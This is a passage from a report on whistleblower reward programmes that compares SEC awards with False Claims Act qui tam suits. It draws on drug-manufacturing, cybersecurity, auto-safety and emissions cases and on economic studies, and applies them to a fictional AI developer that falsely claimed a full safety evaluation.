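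Two rules make it important to file early. Under the first-to-file rule, only the government can join a pending case or bring another suit based on the same facts. If one evaluator sued over the four-week claim and a colleague filed the same allegations a month later, the colleague's suit would fail. The SEC, by contrast, can divide an award between informants who contributed separately. The public-disclosure bar blocks suits that repeat what federal hearings, government reports or the news media have already made public. It does not apply if the government objects to dismissal, or if the relator is an "original source", broadly someone who told the government before the disclosure or who adds materially to it from independent knowledge. An insider with internal logs might well qualify, but would have to argue that in court.

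A company that loses must pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The relator receives 15–25% of the recovery if the government joins the case and 25–30% if it does not. The court can reduce the share of a relator who planned and started the fraud, and a relator convicted of a crime for taking part in it gets nothing. The company must also pay a successful relator's reasonable legal costs.

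Most money recovered under the Act comes from cases that relators started. The Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* reports a record total of more than $6.8 billion, of which more than $5.3 billion came from qui tam suits. Relators filed 1,297 new suits that year, breaking the previous year's record of 980. Health care remains the main source of cases, but the department is putting more resources into tariff evasion, military procurement and cybersecurity compliance, according to Ropes & Gray's *False Claims Act Insights* (2026).

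However, the $6.8 billion includes money that the government may never receive. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes large judgments still under appeal, among them a verdict of about $1.6 billion against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson subsidiary. Without that verdict, 2025 would not have been a record year, since the government obtained $6.1 billion in 2014. The National Law Review's *Government False Claims Recoveries Reach Record High, But Relators See Less Money* (2026) reports that relators received less. Uncollected judgments may partly explain this, because a relator gets a share only once the defendant pays.

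### When the government stays out

An informant whose tip the SEC ignores has almost no recourse. The agency does not have to explain why it did not investigate, and the informant cannot bring an enforcement action in its place. The informant could try other agencies, but would get a share of what those agencies recovered only if the SEC first won its own case or a separate reward law applied.

A relator can continue a lawsuit that the Justice Department declines to join. That right can be worth a lot, as it was in the case against Janssen, which the relators took to trial without the government and won before a jury. But few who continue alone succeed. Mondaq's article on public authority cites data showing that the government joined about 25% of cases from 2009 to mid-2020. About 90% of those cases settled, compared with about 10% of the cases the government declined. Out of 100 suits,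 about 22 would settle with the government's help and seven or eight without it.

These figures do not show how much difference the government's help makes. Its lawyers presumably choose the strongest cases, many of which might have succeeded anyway, and some relators give up when the government declines. Still, roughly a quarter of the settlements came from suits that the government declined to join, and in a system like the SEC's, none of those defendants would have paid.

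The government can also end a case that it declined to join. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and in 2021 she brought a qui tam suit challenging the trials' scientific integrity. The government declined to join the case but later did so to have it dismissed, arguing that her claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would be burdensome to litigate. In November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. Judge Willett (2026) wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* that the claims "remain the Government's to control".

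Jackson's case ended without a trial of her allegations, so it does not show whether they were true. It does show a weakness in using qui tam to expose false claims about safety procedures, because the agency that paid for a product may still want it and may not want a court to examine how the supplier tested it. But the government had to ask a judge for permission to end the case and explain itself in public, whereas the SEC can drop a tip without telling anyone.

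### Is qui tam constitutional?

A relator's right to continue alone also depends on an unsettled constitutional question. Article II of the US Constitution gives executive power to the president, and companies facing qui tam suits argue that Congress cannot hand part of it to private citizens. Holland & Knight's *Tick Tock* sets out three versions of the argument:

- **Appointments Clause:** relators act as officers of the United States, but nobody has appointed them as the Constitution requires.
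- **Vesting Clause:** the power to sue in the government's name belongs to the executive branch.
- **Take Care Clause:** the president must see that the laws are faithfully executed, and cannot do so without adequate control over people who enforce them.

Courts that reject these arguments reply that relators have no government salary or continuing position and use the same legal tools as any other litigant. They add that the government can join, slow down or end a relator's case, and that the earliest Congresses also passed qui tam laws.

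In 2024 a federal judge in Florida accepted the first argument in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates* and declared the qui tam provisions unconstitutional. On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, unanimously set that decision aside, holding that relators are not officers because their position is not "continuing". Four other appeals courts had already rejected the challenge, according to Seyfarth's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions* (2026). The Eleventh Circuit sent the other two arguments back to the Florida court without deciding them, according to Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge but Leaves Open Questions* (2026).

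For now relators can sue as before, but the dispute will probably continue. Three Supreme Court justices, Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett, have said the Court should consider the question in a suitable case. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* concludes that *Zafirov* is unlikely to settle the question. Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause* lists other cases pending in the Third and Fifth Circuits, and says the Justice Department has stepped into one case to defend the law.

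The Third Circuit case is Janssen's appeal against the $1.64 billion verdict. At the hearing in March 2026, one judge repeatedly asked why the challengers were attacking the whole qui tam provision instead of its use in cases that the government has not joined. Mondaq's *The Third Circuit Joins The FCA Constitutionality Debate* takes this as a hint that the judge might favour a narrower ruling. Such a ruling would not affect most of the money the Act usually brings in, but relators could no longer pursue a case without the government, which is the main difference between them and SEC informants.

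### A $20 million recovery under each programme

Suppose the SEC collects $20 million from a company because of one insider's tip. The award must be between $2 million and $6 million. Because the maximum is more than $5 million, the SEC does not presume that the insider should get it, and sets the percentage by weighing the factors described above. An insider who gave important evidence and a lot of help might receive 25%, or $5 million. One who waited two years to report without good reason might receive 15%, or $3 million. The presumption can make the award in a smaller case larger. An insider in a $16 million case would normally receive 30%, or $4.8 million, while one who received 20% in the $20 million case would get $4 million. If the company went bankrupt after paying $8 million of the $20 million, the range would fall to between $0.8 million and $2.4 million.

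If a company charged a federal agency $6 million for work that was worthless because the company had faked the required tests, triple damages would be $18 million, and $2 million in penalties would bring the total to $20 million. The relator would receive between $3 million and $5 million if the government had joined the case, and between $5 million and $6 million if it had not. In practice, companies often settle for less than triple damages, so a $20 million recovery may require a larger fraud.

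The higher share for continuing without the government makes up for only a little of the extra risk. If the relator receives the middle of each range, and the settlement rates above are the chances of being paid, a suit that the government joins is worth $3.6 million on average (90% of $4 million), while one that it declines is worth $550,000 (10% of $5.5 million). This estimate is crude, since it ignores court judgments and assumes that both suits would bring in the same amount, but it helps to explain why a relator's lawyer might drop a case after the government declines it.

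Neither programme guarantees payment by a particular date. An SEC informant must wait for the investigation, the sanction, the collection of the money and then the review of award claims. A relator may wait through a long period of secrecy, a trial and appeals. The three settled qui tam suits for which Dyck, Morse and Zingales reported payments took up to ten years. A relator's name usually becomes public once the court unseals the complaint, because courts rarely let relators stay anonymous after that. An SEC informant may never have to reveal their name outside the agency, although colleagues may still guess who reported. Both programmes include some legal protection from retaliation.

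| | SEC programme | False Claims Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A violation of securities law that leads to sanctions above $1 million | A knowingly false claim for federal money |
| Gatekeeper | The SEC, which alone decides whether to bring a case | The Justice Department decides whether to join; the relator can go on without it, but the department can still ask a court to dismiss the suit |
| Share | 10–30% of the money collected | 15–25% if the government joins, 25–30% if it does not |
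| Anonymity | Available through a lawyer; the SEC learns the name before paying | Secret while the complaint is under seal; the name usually becomes public afterwards |
| Time to payment | No fixed limit; often several years, and only after the SEC has collected money | No fixed limit; often several years, and up to ten in the settled suits above |

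## Have paid insiders exposed false claims about safety procedures in other industries?

Several insiders have earned large rewards for exposing false claims about how companies made, tested or secured their products. The best-documented cases come from drug manufacturing, where US law regulates the process as well as the product. A drug counts as adulterated, and is illegal to sell, if the factory broke the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) manufacturing rules, even if tests find nothing wrong with the drug itself.

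### Mixed-up tablets at GlaxoSmithKline

In the early 2000s, the drugmaker GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) had its most important factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico. In July 2002, the FDA sent the plant a warning letter about contaminated ointment and poorly controlled manufacturing. The agency also told GSK that it would not approve two new drugs made at Cidra until the company had addressed the problems in the letter and inspectors had returned. GSK sent Cheryl Eckard, a manager in its quality-assurance division, to lead a team of more than 100 people assigned to fix the problems.

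Much of what is public about the following months comes from Eckard's *Third Amended Complaint and Jury Demand* (2008). No court tested most of her allegations. She says that a week after she took over the team, a plant manager told senior staff about problems the FDA had not found. The plant had filed at least seven reports with the FDA that year about customers who found the wrong tablets in a bottle, such as two strengths of the same heart drug. Each time, it told the agency that the mix-up was very unlikely to have happened at the plant, once citing "the extensive controls in our packaging areas". In the same period, the plant had recorded nine similar mix-ups of its own. It also had 283 overdue investigations into manufacturing faults and more than 20,000 pieces of equipment that urgently needed calibration.

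Eckard urged two GSK executives responsible for quality to stop shipments, halt production for two weeks and tell the FDA about the mix-ups. According to the complaint, they did none of this. The FDA approved the first of the new drugs that October, and plant managers then disbanded the repair teams. In January 2003 they told the agency that consultants had finished reviewing the laboratory's past investigations, which Eckard says was untrue. She sent seven managers a detailed report in April and received no reply. In May GSK made her redundant against her will. In August, after failing to persuade the company's compliance department, she called the FDA's San Juan office and spent two to three hours describing what she knew.

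Inspectors spent about three months at the plant in 2001 and two in 2002, and found serious violations both times. Jaensch and Fleder (2010), writing on the FDA Law Blog, point out that the agency already knew of manufacturing problems and was discussing them with the company before a dismissed employee's lawsuit turned them into a major case. But the inspectors had no way to compare GSK's letters with its internal records. They needed the plant's own reports of similar incidents to recognise that the reassurances about mix-ups were doubtful. Eckard had seen those reports and knew which managers had received them. Her complaint also alleges that staff destroyed internal audit reports soon after discussing them, although company policy was to keep them for three years.

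Eckard sued under the False Claims Act in February 2004. In October 2010, seven years after she first called the FDA, a GSK subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to selling adulterated drugs. The total payment was $750 million, with $150 million in criminal penalties and $600 million to settle civil claims. The U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million* puts Eckard's reward at about $96 million. That was 22% of the federal government's share of the civil settlement, according to O'Reilly, and she was entitled to a further payment from the states' share.

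The false reassurances were a large part of Eckard's complaint, but the settlement rested mainly on defects in the drugs. In the civil case, the government alleged that GSK had sold batches whose strength, purity or quality differed materially from what the FDA had approved. The criminal charges concerned contaminated products and tablets that split apart. An insider at an AI company might have equally good evidence of a false statement but no defective product to show with it.

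### Invented test dates at Ranbaxy

The lies at Ranbaxy, then India's largest drugmaker, were more like the claim about a four-week evaluation, because many concerned when and how the company had tested its products. Before selling a drug, a manufacturer has to show how long the drug keeps. It stores samples at a fixed temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. In a letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive, the FDA (2009) said that the company had often done these tests on the same day, or within a few days of each other, and reported them as if it had kept to the schedule. Ranbaxy had also kept samples in refrigerators without telling the agency, and submitted production records signed by employees who were not at the factory on the dates shown. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical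 Ranbaxy Laboratories* adds that some of the test data were for samples that did not exist.

Eban (2013) reconstructed the affair in *Dirty medicine* from more than 1,000 confidential company documents and interviews with former and current employees. In August 2004 Ranbaxy's new head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked an engineer named Dinesh Thakur to find out how far the company's data could be trusted. Thakur's staff compared manufacturing records with what Ranbaxy had told regulators in each country. In Brazil, the company had fully and accurately tested only eight of the 163 products approved since 2000. Kumar presented the findings to a board committee, using a slide to report that more than 200 products in more than 40 countries relied partly on fabricated data. He resigned when the directors showed little interest in fixing the problem. Thakur left in April 2005, after the company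 accused him of browsing pornography at work. He says its computer staff planted the evidence.

Thakur says senior managers commonly knew about the fabrication, though a former official he interviewed disputes this. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* says outside consultants had also warned the company, in 2003 and 2005, about violations of manufacturing rules at both factories involved. The FDA heard none of this until Thakur wrote to it.

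FDA inspectors had visited one of the factories, Paonta Sahib, in December 2004 and found nothing wrong. The agency relies on manufacturers to supply honest data, and its inspections abroad were often shorter than a week and announced well in advance. In August 2005 Thakur wrote to several regulators under a false name, in deliberately broken English, and got no answer. He then appealed directly to the head of the FDA, which led to a conference call, and the agency ordered inspections. In an internal memo, the FDA told inspectors to collect documents on the day they asked for them, because Thakur had said that Ranbaxy fabricated records overnight. The FDA still gave the company almost three months' notice. Thakur reported hearing from former colleagues that executives had moved into the factories to produce the missing paperwork.

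The inspectors returned to Paonta Sahib in February 2006 and stayed for five days. They found discarded raw data, patient complaints that had been ignored, and storage chambers full of samples with no logbooks to identify them. The contrast with the visit fourteen months earlier is some of the best evidence in these cases for the value of an insider. Eban's account of earlier fabrication suggests that the first inspectors did not know where to look, though the factory may have got worse between the visits.

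Testing the drugs would have missed much of the fraud. When Ranbaxy later checked 129 of the refrigerated samples, it reported that every result was within the permitted limits, yet all 171 associated test reports had wrong dates. The FDA had found that Ranbaxy's acne drug Sotret deteriorated long before its expiry date, but the company still said in 2008 that the agency's own testing gave no reason to question its products (BioSpace, *Ranbaxy Laboratories Shares Drop 10% as U.S. Bans Drugs*). According to Medical Xpress (2013), nobody knows whether the drugs made any patient ill.

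In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Three concerned adulterated drugs and late reports of failed tests, and four were for knowingly making false statements to the FDA, including wrong dates for stability tests. The company paid $500 million, of which $350 million settled civil claims, and Thakur received about $48.6 million. A false statement about when a test took place can be a felony even if nobody has shown that it harmed a patient. However, Ranbaxy made its statements to a federal agency that required the tests and used the results to decide which drugs to allow.

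The case is weaker evidence that rewards persuade people to speak up. Thakur told Eban that he had no idea what a whistleblower was until March 2007, well over a year after he first wrote to the FDA. The law then gave him access to a lawyer and a financial reason to keep helping. That may have mattered a great deal, because the case took another six years. Eckard also went to the FDA before she sued.

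Even with good information, the FDA did not restrict imports from the two factories until September 2008, three years after Thakur first contacted the agency. It blocked 30 products, including 11 it had approved during those three years. One official wrote to him in 2006 that the agency was under a lot of pressure to approve another Ranbaxy drug. An agency that depends on a company's products may be slow to act on a report about how the company tests them.

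### Security promises in government contracts

False Claims Act cases about cybersecurity are a closer parallel to AI, because they concern software and a company's precautions around it. Aerojet Rocketdyne makes rocket engines for NASA and the US Defense Department, and its contracts required it to protect sensitive technical data on its computers. Brian Markus joined in 2014 to run its cybersecurity compliance. He alleged that the company fell far short of the required controls and misled the agencies about the size of the shortfall. In 2015 he refused to sign statements that the company complied, and reported the matter through its ethics hotline. Aerojet fired him that September, and he sued the following month.

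The agencies were unlikely to notice, since they relied largely on contractors to describe their own security. Aerojet argued that it had told the agencies it did not fully comply and that they had bought its engines anyway. If so, the shortfall might not have been material to the government's decision to pay. In 2019 a federal judge let the case continue, reasoning that disclosing some gaps did not excuse hiding their extent. The Justice Department had declined to join, so Markus pursued the case alone. Aerojet settled for $9 million in 2022, on the second day of trial, and Markus received $2.61 million, or 29%.

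The case against Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, took only about two years. Erica Lenore, a former director who managed products already on the market, sued in 2023. The government alleged that between 2016 and 2023 Illumina sold government agencies machines with vulnerable software and falsely claimed that the software met recognised security standards. It also alleged that the company lacked an adequate programme for finding and fixing such flaws. Illumina denied the allegations but paid $9.8 million in July 2025, of which Lenore received $1.9 million.

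The government argued that Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had ever broken into the machines. By the same reasoning, a developer that sold a model to an agency by citing a four-week test could be liable if it had stopped the test after three days, even if the model did no damage. But Illumina settled, so no court ruled on the argument. The sums were also far smaller than those in the drug cases. One likely reason is that damages depend on what the government lost, which is hard to measure when a machine works and nobody has attacked it.

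### Hyundai, Kia and a reward for road safety

The False Claims Act applied to these four companies because government money was involved. In 2015 Congress created a different kind of reward for car industry employees who tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) about safety defects or breaches of the rules on reporting defects. If the penalties exceed $1 million, the informant receives 10–30% of what the agency collects, and nobody has to show that the government or an investor lost money.

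Kim Gwang-ho, an engineer, had worked at Hyundai for about 25 years when he came across an internal report on engines that could seize while the car was moving and sometimes caught fire. Hyundai had recalled about 470,000 cars in the United States in 2015 and blamed manufacturing debris. Kim believed that the defect affected many more vehicles and that Hyundai was hiding this. In August 2016 he took internal documents to NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator. Regulators could see drivers' complaints, but they relied on manufacturers to tell them what company engineers had found and which cars were affected. Hyundai fired him that November for leaking company information.

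In 2017 Hyundai and its affiliate Kia recalled more than a million additional vehicles. NHTSA concluded in 2020 that the two companies had acted too late and given it inaccurate information. It announced penalties of $210 million, but only $81 million was due in cash. The companies had to spend part of the rest on safety improvements and would owe the remainder only if they broke the agreement. In November 2021 the agency paid Kim more than $24 million, the maximum award of 30% of the cash.

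Kim's award shows that a safety regulator can run a reward programme without treating the violation as fraud. It is weaker evidence about violations that look harmless, because engines had been failing on the road for years and NHTSA was already looking into the recalls.

### What the successful cases had in common

| Case | Written standard | Who relied on the company's claims | Insider's reward | Time from first report or lawsuit to settlement |
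|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSK | FDA manufacturing rules | FDA; government health programmes | About $96 million | 7 years |
| Ranbaxy | FDA rules on manufacturing and stability tests | FDA; government health programmes | About $48.6 million | Nearly 8 years |
| Aerojet Rocketdyne | Security rules in federal contracts | NASA and the Defense Department | $2.61 million | Nearly 7 years |
| Illumina | Recognised cybersecurity standards | Federal agencies that bought the machines | $1.9 million | About 2 years |
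| Hyundai and Kia | Legal duty to report and recall defects | NHTSA | More than $24 million | About 4 years |

Written standards made each accusation specific. The rules required Cidra to carry out particular investigations by set deadlines, so Eckard did not have to persuade anyone that it was generally careless. Most of these standards came from outside the company, whereas a frontier developer often writes its own. The four-week rule in the fictional safety framework would give an insider something definite to cite, but the company could shorten the period to three days in the next version.

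Detailed evidence mattered too. Thakur's vague first letters got no reply, and regulators began to act only after he said he had inside knowledge and answered their questions. Eckard could describe specific meetings and reports. Both had jobs that let them compare internal records with what their companies had told regulators. As in the four-week example, many of their colleagues would have seen only one or the other.

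In every case, a public body had relied on the false claim and could make the company pay. For four of the companies, that body was a customer, so the False Claims Act applied. NHTSA's case against Hyundai did not depend on a purchase, because the agency had its own power to fine. If an AI developer misleads only the general public, there may be no such body, and an insider's evidence may lead to bad publicity but no penalty from which to pay a reward.

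The FDA could also understand what its informants gave it. Its inspectors knew what stability records should look like, so they could see why it mattered that storage chambers had no logbooks. An agency without staff who can read an evaluation log would need the insider, or hired experts, to explain why a run that stopped on the third day was a problem.

Like most of the cases in Beri and Baker's sample, these are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often rewards work.

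### Why nobody at Volkswagen spoke up in time

Volkswagen's diesel engines could not meet American limits on nitrogen oxides without making the cars less attractive to buyers. From 2006, according to facts the company admitted in its 2017 guilty plea, its engineers developed software that recognised an emissions test and fully cleaned the exhaust only during the test. Some engineers objected, but a manager allowed the project to continue and told those present, in effect, not to get caught. The company eventually installed such software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

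Government laboratories missed the deception because Volkswagen had designed it to defeat their test. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for a non-profit group, uncovered the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. Volkswagen gave Californian regulators false explanations for more than a year, until an employee disobeyed instructions and told them about the software in August 2015. By then the regulators were threatening to withhold approval for the next year's models.

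Much of what helped the other informants was also available at Volkswagen. The law set a numerical limit on emissions, the software itself was evidence, and regulators had the expertise to understand it. But the US Clean Air Act capped rewards at $10,000, and NHTSA's programme did not yet exist and would not have covered emissions. The SEC might have paid for a tip, since Volkswagen sold bonds to American investors, but an engineer in Germany had little reason to think of exhaust software as securities fraud. Germany also had no general law protecting whistleblowers until 2023.

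No one can say whether a larger reward would have changed anything. Fear of punishment probably kept at least some people quiet. In November 2015, two months after the scandal became public, Volkswagen promised not to fire or seek damages from employees who told its investigators what they knew, and about 50 came forward. They risked much less than they would have in 2006, because the secret was already out and keeping quiet had become dangerous too.

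## Do rewards bring in more true reports, or more false ones?

Dyck, Morse and Zingales compared health care with other industries, but this comparison cannot isolate the effect of a reward. However, American courts and legislatures have changed rewards at different times in different places, and economists have used these changes to estimate how informants and companies respond.

### Three rulings that made qui tam suits more lucrative

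The most direct evidence comes from Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, who studied 5,138 qui tam suits from 1994 to 2012. A federal appeals court binds only the lower courts in its own region, or circuit, so a ruling can raise the likely reward in some states and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The study uses three such rulings:

- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit limited the Justice Department's power over settlements in cases it had not joined. Relators could then offer a company a wider release from liability in return for more money.
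- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit let relators recover more than they had alleged in their first complaint.
- In 2007 the Seventh Circuit allowed penalties far larger than the government's loss.

The researchers compared courts bound by each ruling with courts in other regions, before and after the ruling. Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits where the rewards had risen. The Justice Department's average investigation also became 36.5% longer, which suggests that most of the extra suits were not baseless, because the department would probably have disposed of baseless suits quickly. The share of suits it joined and the share that ended in a settlement both rose, apparently by about three percentage points.

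The average settlement rate was 18.5%. If a court received 100 suits before a ruling, 18 or 19 would settle. After the ruling, it would receive about 107, and about 23 would settle. Four or five more suits would settle, and two or three more would not. On this rough calculation, larger rewards brought in more good cases and more bad ones, but the good cases increased more.

The calculation treats a settlement as a sign that a suit had merit. This is a particular problem for the 1994 ruling because it changed how relators and companies bargained. Dey and colleagues note that the ruling may also have led the Justice Department to join more cases to prevent collusive deals. Settlements and government involvement could therefore have increased even if the suits were no better than before. A longer investigation could also mean either that the evidence was promising or that it was hard to interpret.

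The researchers found evidence against two other explanations for the increase. Relators can often choose where to sue, but the number of suits in other regions did not fall, so the increase probably did not come only from relators moving their cases. The effects were also much smaller for suits that the government started itself, which suggests that prosecutors had not simply become more active in those regions. However, the study relies on only three rulings, and its data omit about 2,500 suits from the period that remained secret. It also measures the effect of making a large reward somewhat larger. Offering a reward where none existed, as a programme for false AI safety claims would do, might have a bigger or different effect.

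The study also gives a less bleak picture of relators' finances than Dyck, Morse and Zingales did. Relators later earned about $5,500 to $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues from the same company, although the researchers had to estimate income from the neighbourhoods where people lived. They put the average expected reward at about $140,000, based on an 18.5% chance of receiving a 20% share of a $3.8 million settlement. Inventing a fraud would still be a slow and unreliable way to get rich, because the average successful relator waited four years for the money and most relators received nothing.

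### Do informants make cases stronger?

A true report is of little use if the authorities would have built the same case without it. In *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, Call, Martin and colleagues (2018) compared US enforcement cases over misleading financial accounts with and without an employee whistleblower. Cases with a whistleblower ended in higher penalties for companies and employees, and longer prison sentences for executives. Regulators also began proceedings sooner in these cases.

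An earlier draft, *The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015), covered 1,133 cases from 1978 to 2012, 145 of which involved a whistleblower. According to its summary, a whistleblower's involvement was associated with about $77 million more in penalties for the company and nearly 22 more months in prison for employees. These cases also took about ten months longer in total. That is compatible with the later finding, because a case can start sooner and still take longer to finish, especially if the whistleblower supplies more evidence to examine.

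The researchers accounted for many differences between the frauds, including their length, the number of senior executives involved and the fall in the share price when they became public. Even so, employees may be more likely to report the most blatant frauds, which would attract heavy penalties even without a whistleblower. The study also leaves out every tip that did not lead to enforcement, so it cannot show how many reports were false.

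The 2018 article does not measure the effect of paying people. It identified whistleblowers partly from 934 complaints to the US labour safety agency between 2002 and 2010, in which employees claimed that their employers had punished them for reporting financial misconduct. Most of these complaints predate the SEC's reward programme. The results suggest that employees' information is valuable, but not that a reward is necessary to obtain it.

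### Do rewards prevent fraud?

Rewards could also deter companies from committing fraud. In that case, counting reports would understate the value of rewards, because deterred fraud produces no reports.

Leder-Luis (2023), in *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, looked for this effect in Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older and disabled people. He studied dozens of successful qui tam suits against hundreds of defendants, divided into four groups, each about one kind of treatment that providers had allegedly billed for improperly. To estimate what Medicare would have spent without the suits, he combined spending on similar treatments that the suits did not affect, choosing a mix that had followed the same path as spending on the treatments in question before the suits. Spending on some of those treatments had grown unusually, so he also matched them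 with others where spending had grown similarly in earlier or later years.

Spending on the disputed treatments fell well below this estimate. The savings over the first five years were $18.9 billion, after subtracting any increase in spending on substitutes. The settlements totalled $1.9 billion. The ratio of savings to settlements varied widely between the four groups and averaged 6.8. By comparison, Leder-Luis estimates that the federal government spent less than $108.5 million on all whistleblower suits under the False Claims Act in 2018.

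However, he chose some of the largest successful suits, so an average suit would probably save much less. He also does not estimate what would have happened without the False Claims Act. Government investigators might have found some of these frauds themselves, and their suits might have deterred other hospitals just as much. Some of the savings might also have come from doctors no longer providing treatment that patients needed. He found no sign of harm to patients, but he examined their health in only one of the four groups.

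Leder-Luis also points out a weakness in how the Act pays relators. Their reward depends on the money the government has already lost, so they receive nothing for the future fraud their suit prevents. This could matter a great deal for AI. A report about the fictional developer's three-day test might stop the company from cutting short the tests on its next ten models, but the informant's share would depend only on the penalty for that one test.

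Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, studied what happened when the SEC began offering rewards in 2011. The new programme covered all listed US companies at almost the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group. But by 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own false claims laws that covered financial fraud. If the pension fund of one of these states owned shares in a company, someone who exposed false accounts there might already have been able to claim a reward for uncovering a fraud against the state. The SEC programme should therefore have made less difference to these companies than to others, so Berger and Lee used them as the comparison group.

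The study measured fraud with the F-score, which estimates how likely it is that managers have manipulated a company's published accounts. After 2011, the estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% at companies newly exposed to whistleblower rewards, compared with those already covered by state laws. It had also fallen by 11.5% when companies first became subject to the state laws, and by more where the rewards were larger. Lee's earlier doctoral dissertation estimated the effect of the state laws at 7%, so the size of the estimate depends a good deal on the method.

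The F-score measures how suspicious the accounts look, not how much fraud there is. Managers who feared a whistleblower might have made their accounts look more ordinary without becoming more honest. The Dodd-Frank Act also strengthened protection against retaliation when it introduced the rewards, so the rewards may not explain the whole effect. The finding that larger state rewards had a larger effect is some evidence that money mattered. Berger and Lee did not estimate what the programme cost companies.

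Both studies depend on data that have no equivalent for safety procedures. Medicare records every bill, and listed companies publish their accounts, so researchers can look for changes in behaviour that nobody reported. Nobody outside a frontier developer can count how many evaluations it cut short last year. If a reward made developers more honest about their testing, researchers might find that very hard to prove.

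### False reports

Fewer than 30% of the suits whose court documents Dey and colleagues obtained ended in a settlement. In an earlier paper, *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Heese, Dey and Pérez-Cavazos, 2019), the same researchers said that a similar figure raised the concern that rewards trigger many meritless allegations. After comparing the regions with and without the court rulings, they concluded that larger rewards did not mainly produce meritless suits. The two findings are compatible, because most suits may fail even if a larger reward brings in relators whose suits are a little better than average.

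An honest report can also fail. The informant may be right but unable to prove it, or may have misunderstood what they saw. An AI evaluator who finds only three days of test results might not know that another team completed the remaining twenty-five. Punishing fabrication would not prevent this kind of mistake, and might discourage honest people from reporting when they are unsure of their facts.

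Rodrigues (2022) argues in *Optimizing Whistleblowing* that legislators and scholars have overlooked the question of how many meritless claims to tolerate in order to get the right amount of whistleblowing. The answer depends on how much harm meritless claims do compared with missed true reports. It is unlikely to be zero, since the only sure way to avoid meritless claims is to accept no reports at all.

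Givati's work on whistleblower rewards shows why the number of false reports may be a poor guide to the harm they do. In the model in *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (Givati, 2016), rewards work better than hiring more investigators if the risk of a false report is small. In *Of snitches and riches* (Givati, 2018), the important quantity is the likelihood that a false report succeeds. False reports that quickly fail waste investigators' time but do little to weaken a company's reason to obey the law. Successful ones do more damage, because a company that expects to be punished even if it behaves well has less to gain from behaving well.

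Suppose the penalty for a false safety claim is $100 million. If an insider has a 40% chance of reporting the claim and the report has a 90% chance of succeeding, the company's expected penalty is $36 million. An honest company faces only the risk of a false report.

| Situation | Chance that someone falsely accuses an honest company | Chance that the accusation succeeds | Honest company's expected penalty | Expected saving from being honest |
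|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few false reports, which rarely succeed | 10% | 2% | $0.2 million | $35.8 million |
| Many false reports, which rarely succeed | 50% | 2% | $1 million | $35 million |
| Many false reports, which often succeed | 50% | 50% | $25 million | $11 million |

Five times as many false reports reduce the saving by only $0.8 million, whereas a higher success rate removes most of it.

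The example also helps explain one of Givati's more surprising conclusions, that a larger reward may be needed when false reports are more likely to succeed. In the last row, suppose a larger reward raised the chance of a true report from 40% to 60% without increasing false reports. The dishonest company's expected penalty would rise to $54 million, and the saving from honesty would recover to $29 million. But if the larger reward also raised the chance of a false report from 50% to 90%, the saving would fall to $9 million. The outcome depends on whether the money attracts more truthful people or more liars.

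*Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* (Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo, 2017) adds penalties for fabricated reports to this kind of analysis. In their model, a government has to balance the reward, the punishment for lying and the standard of proof. Where retaliation is severe, informants need larger rewards, which in turn require tougher penalties for lying. The paper concludes that rewards are unsuitable where courts make too many mistakes or punish false reports too lightly.

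The danger from false reports depends heavily on the type of claim and on the agency's technical staff. A false report that the fictional developer had stopped its four-week test on the third day would probably fail, because run logs and access records would show that the test had continued. A false accusation that managers had never intended to keep a promise would be harder to disprove, because it depends on what they were thinking. An agency that could not interpret an evaluation log would make more mistakes with both kinds of claim.

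### Could money weaken moral motives?

Some people report wrongdoing because they think reporting it is right. An offer of money might make reporting feel like a sale, or make colleagues see it that way. Psychologists and economists call this crowding out. If the effect were strong enough, a reward could reduce the number of reports.

Surveys show that whistleblowers often have moral motives even when they are offered a reward. Beri and Baker cite a study of pharmaceutical insiders who had brought qui tam suits and stood to gain a share of the recovery. The insiders most often gave integrity, justice and altruism as their reasons. However, they had an incentive to describe themselves favourably, and the study could not include anyone who had stayed silent because the reward put them off.

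*Motivating Whistleblowers*, a 2020 laboratory study by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, let participants in the role of employees report a manager whose lawbreaking helped the firm and harmed the public. Rewards made reporting significantly more common and did not substantially crowd out other motives. Letting members of the public express approval or disapproval of the employee's choice encouraged reporting when they understood the harm, but discouraged it when they did not. That is a bad sign for AI evaluators, since few people would understand at once why a short test mattered.

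Other experiments suggest that money encourages reporting. Dey and colleagues cite one study in which internal auditors were more likely to report wrongdoing if their employer offered an incentive, and another with similar results for business students.

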